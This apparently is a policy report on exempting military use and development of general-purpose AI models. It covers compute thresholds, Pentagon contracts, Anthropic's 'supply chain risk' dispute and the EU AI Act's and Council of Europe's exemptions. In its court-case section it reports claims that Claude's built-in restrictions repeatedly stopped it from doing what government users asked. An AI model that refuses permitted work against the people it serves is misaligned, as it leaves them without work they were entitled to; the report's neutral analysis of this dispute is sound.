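# Exempting military use or military development of general-purpose AI models

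## How general-purpose models are built, and what a military exemption can exempt

A military exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that excludes military activities, actors or purposes from a law or agreement. Rules on artificial intelligence usually contain one. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

A military exemption is fairly easy to apply to a product with one use. It would cover a program that picks artillery targets, but not one that reads hospital X-rays. General-purpose AI models are harder because one model can do many tasks and companies can build it into many products. The same model can draft a marketing email and summarise an intercepted message. The effect of an exemption on such a model depends on which stage of its development or use the exemption covers.

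### From raw data to a paying customer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

To build a general-purpose model, developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out some harmful content, and put the rest into a form that the model can learn from.

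The next step is pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its "weights") whenever the model makes mistakes. A language model's only task at this stage is to predict the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

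Post-training is the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour or add skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples; the *Report* mentions a large collection of radiological images. A developer could use the same procedure with satellite photographs in which armoured vehicles are marked. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. A developer can post-train the same base model several times on different material, producing a different version each time.

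In the remaining stages, developers turn the model into something people can use. They combine it with an interface, content filters, web access and other software to make a "system". ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Developers then deploy the system, often by letting customers' software send requests to it, or they publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Afterwards they keep the model up to date, mostly by fine-tuning it further, because repeating pre-training would cost too much.

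### Where the money goes, and when the customer appears

Developers spend large sums on a model before any customer sees it, and the final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of their research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and unreleased models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% respectively. These figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computation is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

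Running models for customers is expensive too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Its spending has grown quickly since, reaching nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of the research spending isn't tied to a single product. An experiment that reveals a better way to train models improves every version the company sells afterwards, whoever buys it.

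It is harder to say at which stage a model's capabilities appear. Pre-training lays the foundation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that the amount of computation used in pre-training predicts a model's general performance well but its performance on any single task poorly. Post-training can then improve a model substantially with little additional computation. They cite an experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as the original training.

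The balance is also shifting from pre-training toward post-training. By one estimate, fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 took only about 1% as much computation as its pre-training, whereas the Chinese developer DeepSeek put roughly 20% of the training computation for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. Pre-training still gives a model its breadth, but a growing part of its skill comes later.

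The customer's purpose also usually becomes visible late. Pre-training on general data looks the same whether the first buyer will be a bank or an air force. The first signs of the purpose appear in post-training, when someone chooses examples that teach a particular task, and it becomes clear at deployment, when a named customer connects the model to its own files and equipment. A ministry might, however, commission a model before training begins, or supply secret data for it. If it commissions the model, the purpose exists from the start, but it is written in a contract, and an outsider monitoring the chips would not learn it.

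### Counting the computation

The amount of computation used to train a model is visible early, unlike the model's purpose. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A training run's total FLOP is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

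There are two common ways to estimate the total. One works from the hardware: the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of that speed the run really used. The other works from the model, and for a standard language model it is a short formula:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (text fragments) used in training. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about 83 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they recommend that developers report both.

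A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once a training run passes a set number of FLOP. Lawmakers have reason to like it because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, outsiders can check the figure without seeing inside the model, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The developer can also estimate the total in advance. Erben and colleagues think that a company typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that it will cross the threshold. At that point it may not have any customers for the model.

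Compute thresholds are limited because compute is only a proxy for capability. Each year, better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations, and post-training can add skills while adding little to the total compute used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but one that does not establish how dangerous those models are.

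The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many models of earlier generations.

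American measures already use the higher figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere. President Trump later revoked the order, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often follow it in setting a high training threshold. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most capable models, sets the threshold at 10^26. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. An amendment that became law in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the count includes both the original training run and later modifications,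 so the total for a military version tuned from an existing model includes the computation used to train that model.

The most capable general-purpose models are now well past both thresholds. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, that of Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one. Larger runs may exist, since Grok 4 came out in 2025 and developers often keep their figures private. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the most capable models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs of 2026 would exceed 10^27 FLOP. The published estimates are rough, and even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

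### What a carve-out can attach to

A military exemption from an AI rule can depend on how the finished model is used, who trained it, or what it was trained for.

A use-based carve-out exempts what someone does with a finished model, such as choosing targets or analysing intelligence. A development-based carve-out exempts the training itself, either because it has a military purpose or because of who carries it out. A carve-out that depends on who trains the model is called owner-based, and it usually exempts a state developer, meaning a government body or an entity that the rule treats as one.

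Existing laws already mix these elements. The RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research, so the exemption depends on both the developer and the purpose. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists an exemption for lawful activity of the federal government, which depends on who is acting rather than on who trained the model. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is still a frontier developer under SB 53, whoever its customers are.

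Purpose is the most natural thing to exempt and the hardest to observe, since it lies in what the developer intends. Drafters who want to shield military training without judging intentions can use the identity of the developer as a substitute. Or they can give up exemptions for training altogether and adopt threshold coverage, a rule that reaches every training run above a set amount of computation, with no exception for owner or purpose. Some proposals for an international treaty on AI take that course. The main designs then look like this:

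| Design | What is exempt | What triggers the exemption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting military end uses | Military use of a finished model | What the end user does with the model | The defence ministry in the first instance, then any court or regulator with authority over it |
| Exempting state developers | All training by state developers | Who trains the model | Whoever defines or lists the state developers, normally the state itself |
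| Threshold coverage | No training run above the line | Nothing; duties begin at a set number of FLOP | Whoever measures the computation |

### One company, one base model, two customers

In a hypothetical case, a private company trains one base model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. It sells one version to the public and supplies a tuned version to a defence ministry. Current defence contracts include similar arrangements.

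To convert computation into cost, Denain and Wu divide the total FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, working at a quarter of that speed, would need about 560 million hours for the run, so 200,000 such chips would need nearly four months. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $1.1 billion, or roughly $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion across the ranges that Denain and Wu allow for efficiency and price. Newer chips would do the work for less. Either way, the ministry benefits from a run that would be very expensive for it to repeat.

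If tuning took 1% of the computation, as Erben and colleagues estimate it did for Llama 3, the ministry's version would take another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in force. If tuning took a fifth of the total, as post-training did for DeepSeek's R1, it would take 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold even without counting the base model.

If the law exempts military end uses, it does not apply to the ministry's analysts when they use their version of the model. This leaves open whether the law still covers the training run behind that version and the tuning the company did solely for the ministry.

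If the exemption is for state developers, the rule has to specify whether a private company working to a ministry's order counts as one. If it does, the rule also has to specify whether the exemption covers only the tuned version or the base model that the public uses as well. The ministry might instead buy the base model and tune it in its own data centre, and the rule would have to address that case too.

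Threshold coverage avoids all of this because it applies to any training run above the threshold, whoever the customers are. The difficulty is getting governments to agree to it. A defence ministry may not let outsiders examine the training of a model its officers rely on, or of a model it trained itself.

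## How the same models reach civilian and military customers

Several real companies resemble the one in that example, with one base model and two customers. On 14 July 2025 the US defence department (the Pentagon) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude. All four were already selling their models to the public, and the Pentagon presented this as an advantage. Its chief digital and AI officer, Doug Matty, spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions" for combat, intelligence and office work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

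### What the companies agreed to do

Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted.

Each company agreed to give the Pentagon access to its best language models and to build prototype tools, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes later became the basis of the tools the Pentagon runs on its classified networks.

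The four contracts also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, plans for future use of AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what the next ones will probably be able to do. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

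Military customers may therefore influence a model before its training has finished. A developer that knows which tests an air force cares about can work on the abilities they measure in its next general model, which hospitals and banks would also receive. Nothing in the released papers establishes that this has happened, but the contracts allow it, and an outsider examining the finished model would have trouble telling which improvements began with a military request.

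The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts. Her objection would be stronger under a broad military exemption, because the developer's forecast might then be the main assessment the military customer receives.

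After 2025, new versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver. The government blacked out these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. Another version of that contract includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this version was a draft they never adopted.

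### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Military staff use commercial models on both unclassified and classified systems. Much of the unclassified work goes through GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the platform added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's version of Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

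The Pentagon built the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, but far fewer may use it.

Much of the work on GenAI.mil is ordinary office work. The Pentagon's announcement describes ChatGPT Mil as offering "a familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. A sergeant who does this uses the model much as a clerk at an insurance company does.

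The military version can be less useful than the civilian one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the software around the model. GenAI.mil, for instance, could not connect to an email inbox or let other programs send requests to the models. This is one anonymous person's experience, but it fits the distinction between a model and the system built around it, since the Pentagon can buy an excellent model and still run it in a poor system.

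In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model running on the classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). That changed in May, when the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, which the German broadcaster DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Oracle became the eighth, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. OpenAI, Google and the startup Reflection develop models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out the computers that models run on, and Nvidia is best known for the chips.

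A model can also reach soldiers inside another company's product. Claude, for example, was part of the Maven Smart System, which the defence contractor Palantir built to sort and analyse intelligence. During the American campaign in Iran in early 2026, Maven used classified data to suggest targets and rank them in real time, according to *Washington Post* sources cited by McNamee. Claude processed information for the system and, as Scientific American notes, cannot fire a weapon.

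With so many links in the chain, the developer may know little about the final use. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reports. Any rule that depends on how the military uses a model would therefore need information from the military.

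### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. These details come from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

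According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior Pentagon official objected that the two prohibited categories had wide grey areas. The official argued that the military could not negotiate with a supplier over individual uses or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. The Pentagon also held that it should be able to use software it had bought for any lawful purpose.

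Anthropic opposed using its models for fully autonomous weapons because it did not consider current models reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans because it regarded this as a violation of fundamental rights. It supported all other lawful national security uses and said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out, Executive Gov reported. OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified networks on the day the deadline expired.

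OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon appears to have accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it rejected from another company. The wording may differ in ways that matter, but outsiders can't fully compare the two sets of limits because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract.

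Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic's products were a "supply chain risk", and the company received the notice the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Meanwhile, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep supplying its models so that troops would not lose them during major combat operations.

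### Two courts and two conclusions

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In San Francisco, it challenged his use of a defence procurement statute. It challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington and the only court that hears such cases.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one, which concerned the president's authority. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association.

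The D.C. Circuit came to the opposite conclusion on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, and voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a disagreement between the company and the Pentagon over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas.

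This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its two exceptions had not affected any mission, though they could both be true if Claude refused those tasks for unrelated reasons. Either way, the Pentagon was worried about the model's behaviour as well as the contract. Training shapes that behaviour, so the argument about military use had become partly an argument about how Anthropic had trained Claude.

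The judges disagreed most sharply over the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 law covers acts that sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system so as to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that the words do not require a bad motive, because to "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and to "deny" can mean to decline to grant something.

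Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at people who subvert systems on purpose and by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, whose members include companies that could be in that position, sides with her.

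The two courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

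On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

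Anthropic's limits worked like a private rule on military use, and the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set one. It might object less to limits that Congress or a treaty imposed, since "all lawful purposes" leaves room for the law to prohibit some uses. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to public regulation than it may first appear.

### Replacing one commercial model with others

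After the order to remove Claude, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's new AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran. Some parts of the armed forces moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

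The delay occurred because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and every replacement needed security approval before it could connect to a classified network, according to Scientific American. People who had worked with Claude for months also had to learn where the new models tended to make mistakes.

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Michael was defending the policy and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reasons to describe the switch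 as painless, but it did take place while American forces were relying on the software.

The replacements were also commercial models. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He thought the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the leader in AI changes so often. His solution was to buy from several companies, and Vincent describes no plan for the Pentagon to train its own frontier model.

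Private companies trained both the models that the Pentagon removed and the ones it brought in, and they sell the same families of models to the public. An exemption limited to government laboratories would have covered none of those training runs. A limit on large commercial training runs would affect what the Pentagon could buy, even if the rule exempted every military use.

### How much of the money comes from defence

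Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract, in a little over a day.

Anthropic's contract would have paid out over a longer period. OpenAI's equivalent runs for two years. If Anthropic's had also run for two years and paid in full, it would have brought in about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the company's third-quarter revenue. The share would have been larger in July 2025, when Anthropic was a much smaller company.

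The $200 million ceiling excludes what military users pay for a model through Palantir or a cloud provider, and any separate deals with intelligence agencies. Later contracts may also be bigger. Even if the true figure for defence revenue were ten times as high, it would be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's sales.

The Pentagon can still hurt a supplier far more than these figures suggest, and the larger threat to Anthropic was to its civilian business. In March its executives told a federal court that the blacklisting could cut the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters. Hegseth had announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic disputed his authority to impose this ban. In the filing for its planned share sale, the company also warned investors that customers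 might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Civilian customers, together with investors, also pay for most of the training, which is why the Pentagon can get a frontier model cheaply. The hypothetical run in the previous section cost about $1.1 billion, so a $200 million contract would cover less than a fifth of it, even if all the money went to training.

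### What is still secret

The government has not yet released the contracts under which Google and xAI supply models for the classified networks, and it has redacted much of OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly which versions run there, how far they differ from the public ones, or whether anything the companies learn from military work ends up in the models they sell to everyone else.

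Members of Congress, like the public, often cannot see whether military AI complies with the laws of war, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Pentagon itself may lack the data to check how well many of these systems perform, because they are proprietary.

There is also no public evidence that any armed force has trained a frontier-scale base model solely for its own use. Vincent calls the versions on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which suggests they are modified commercial models. Stanley told Bloomberg in March that the Pentagon was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models), and the contracts it signed two months later were with commercial suppliers.

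The United States could afford such a project. A $1.1 billion training run would cost about 0.1% of the Pentagon's budget, which is close to a trillion dollars a year. The whole project would cost more, since final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. At that ratio, a military laboratory would need more than $11 billion for computing, or about 1% of the budget, before paying any researchers.

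In return, the Pentagon would have a model that no supplier could restrict or withdraw, and it could use secret data from the start of training. But commercial models would keep improving, so the Pentagon would have to train a new model every year or so to match what it could buy.

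## Exempting military end uses

Armed forces mostly buy models that companies have already trained for general use, so lawmakers can keep their rules on training and exempt only military use of the finished model. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. Its military exemption is one long sentence in Article 2(3), and nearly every phrase affects the exemption's scope.

In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an earlier, broader version that exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, then chairing the member states' negotiations, added national security to the exemption. Both versions appear in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which wanted a narrower exemption.

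The final text drops the word "developed" and exempts AI systems only when someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them for the exempt purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page still describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed for" military purposes, which is closer to the old proposal than to the law. A 2026 regulation revised several of the Act's starting dates, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), but the military exemption is unchanged.

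### The exemption phrase by phrase

The exemption covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they meet its conditions, so the same system can be exempt for some activities and covered by the Act for others. For example, the Act would not apply to a program that interprets satellite photographs when an army uses it to count tanks, but it would apply when an insurer uses the program to assess flood damage.

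Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists the activities that can be exempt. A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count cloud access, downloads, physical copies and products with the system built in as ways of making a system available.

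Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, to a customer or within the developer's own organisation, for the purpose the developer intended. "Use" is broader, and the Commission takes it to cover any later point in the system's life, including when someone builds it into a larger system, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven. The exemption does not list pre-training. The phrase "with or without modification" means an army can adapt a civilian product and keep the exemption.

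The strictest word in the exemption is "exclusively", because one civilian purpose brings a system under the Act even if its main purpose is military. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify as saying that even brief civilian use is enough.

The test applies to each activity separately. A company that sells the same system to the police and the army fails the test because the system has two purposes. An army that uses the system only for military work passes. The seller therefore has duties under the Act, but the army, as the user, does not.

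The exemption also applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor has the same exemption as a ministry when it does the same work. The Commission gives the example of a private firm that an intelligence agency hires to identify people by their faces in real time. By the same logic, being an army is not enough to qualify for the exemption.

This makes office work in a defence ministry hard to classify. A European ministry might use a tool like the Pentagon's GenAI.mil to screen job applicants. A guide from the compliance firm Modulos, *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, treats recruitment software in defence ministries as civilian and usually high-risk. A ministry could reply that recruitment serves a military purpose because defence depends on recruits. ECNL complained that the draft Act did not define a military purpose, and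 the final Act doesn't either.

A further sentence exempts systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American system that sends reports to a European air force would be an example.

### When a system moves between military and civilian use

Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

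Suppose an army develops a system to find people in rubble, and a civilian rescue service borrows it after an earthquake. According to *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, the Act applies to the system when it is used for the rescue work, even if the loan is temporary. The rescue service has to make sure that the system complies, and the Commission expects it to check this before using it.

A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to make it comply with the Act, but its military customers' use of the system is exempt. If an army adopts a product that was sold only for civilian purposes, the army's use is also exempt, and the Act continues to apply to everyone else's.

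Ensuring compliance is harder for the rescue service than for a company that expects both military and civilian customers. The company can document its data and tests as it works, while the rescue service has to establish the same facts afterwards, and some of the records may be classified.

The recital's opening sentence leaves out the article's word "exclusively", and on its own would exempt more systems. But the recital goes on to bring mixed-purpose systems under the Act, which would make little sense without that word, and the article takes precedence anyway. The Commission also reads the exemption as requiring exclusive use, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the meaning.

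### Does the exemption cover models?

The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only "AI systems", but Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models" that serve only scientific research, and Article 2(8) also mentions both when it exempts research, testing and development before release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from its duties for systems, so if the military exemption covers only systems, a company that sells a general-purpose model to an army still has the duties for models.

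The drafting history supports this reading. In the Slovenian text that ECNL reprinted, the two research exemptions mentioned only systems. The legislators later added models to both, but not to the military exemption. This may have been an oversight, but they clearly could have added the word there too.

The timing of the duties supports the same conclusion, since a provider may have had them for months by the time an army buys its model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duties apply from then on and through later modifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that providers must notify the Commission while still developing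 a model that poses large-scale risks.

There is also a practical reason to keep the duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training establishes a model's dangerous capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. Examining a single application cannot reveal all of these capabilities.

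A government that wanted a wider exemption could rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which exclude areas outside EU law from the Act and protect member states' powers over national security. Neither point is limited to systems, so the government could argue that a model trained solely for its army falls within its national security powers. Recital 24 supports this argument because it bases the exemption partly on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states alone.

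The Court of Justice has been sceptical of such arguments. In 2020 it held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a government's measure from EU law. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly.

Whether the duties apply also depends on how a model reaches its user. The Act applies to systems placed on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether models that a company uses only internally therefore escape the Act. It sets out a broad interpretation under which making a model available within the provider's own business would count as placing it on the market.

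A defence ministry that trained a model for its own officers would have a stronger case for exemption than a company would, because the ministry sells nothing and is not obviously a business. A company that sells a model to a ministry is plainly engaged in commerce, so it would have to argue that a secret contract with one government is not part of the EU market.

The company could also build its model into a system and deliver only the system. Pistillo reads recital 97 as treating a model as on the market once its provider has put a system containing it into service. If Article 2(3) exempts that system, it is unclear whether the model inside still counts as on the market.

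These disputes matter most for a model that only an army receives. They matter much less if the model also has civilian customers, because selling it to the public triggers the duties whichever interpretation of the military exemption is right.

### The Council of Europe's wider exemption

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI with a much wider exemption. Non-European states including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan took part in the negotiations. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. It also lets each country exempt activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that relate to protecting its national security.

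The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024) describes the "lifecycle" of an AI system as everything from its design to its retirement, including collecting data, building models and fine-tuning existing ones. A country can therefore leave the training of a model for its intelligence service outside the treaty, so the exemption covers development as well as use.

The national security exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The treaty still covers work on a dual-use system to the extent that the developer intends the system for other purposes. The explanatory report describes no similar limit on the national defence exemption. Its two-sentence comment on that exemption gives no test for when a general-purpose model becomes a defence matter.

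The negotiators took the defence wording from the Council of Europe's own Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The exemption therefore reflects a long-standing limit on the organisation's remit, as well as any judgement about AI. The explanatory report adds that other international law still applies to military AI, and that national security activities must respect human rights treaties.

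Critics think this is too broad. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, who doubts that anyone can enforce a convention so "fraught with caveats". It adds that a country can present almost anything as a matter of national security in tense times. Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the same organisation oversees, has no such exclusion.

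### The company with two customers

The two exemptions produce different results if the hypothetical company with one base model and two customers sells in the EU and the ministry it supplies belongs to a member state that has joined the treaty.

| Activity | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | Covered, because the company also sells the model to the public | Covered for its civilian purposes; the effect of the ministry's order is unclear |
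| Tuning a version solely for the ministry | Disputed, because the exemption names systems and not models | Exempt |
| A bank's use of the public version | Covered | Covered |
| Military analysts' use of the tuned version | Exempt | Exempt |
| Police use of the tuned version in ordinary investigations | Covered | Covered, unless national security is at stake |

The second row also depends on whether the company or the ministry counts as the provider of the tuned version.

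### Why exempting use can work

The AI Act's approach suits this company fairly well. The company does not need to know who will buy the model when it begins pre-training, because its duties are the same for any buyer. The exempt activity comes later and has an identifiable user, and someone in the ministry can be responsible for deciding whether a task is military.

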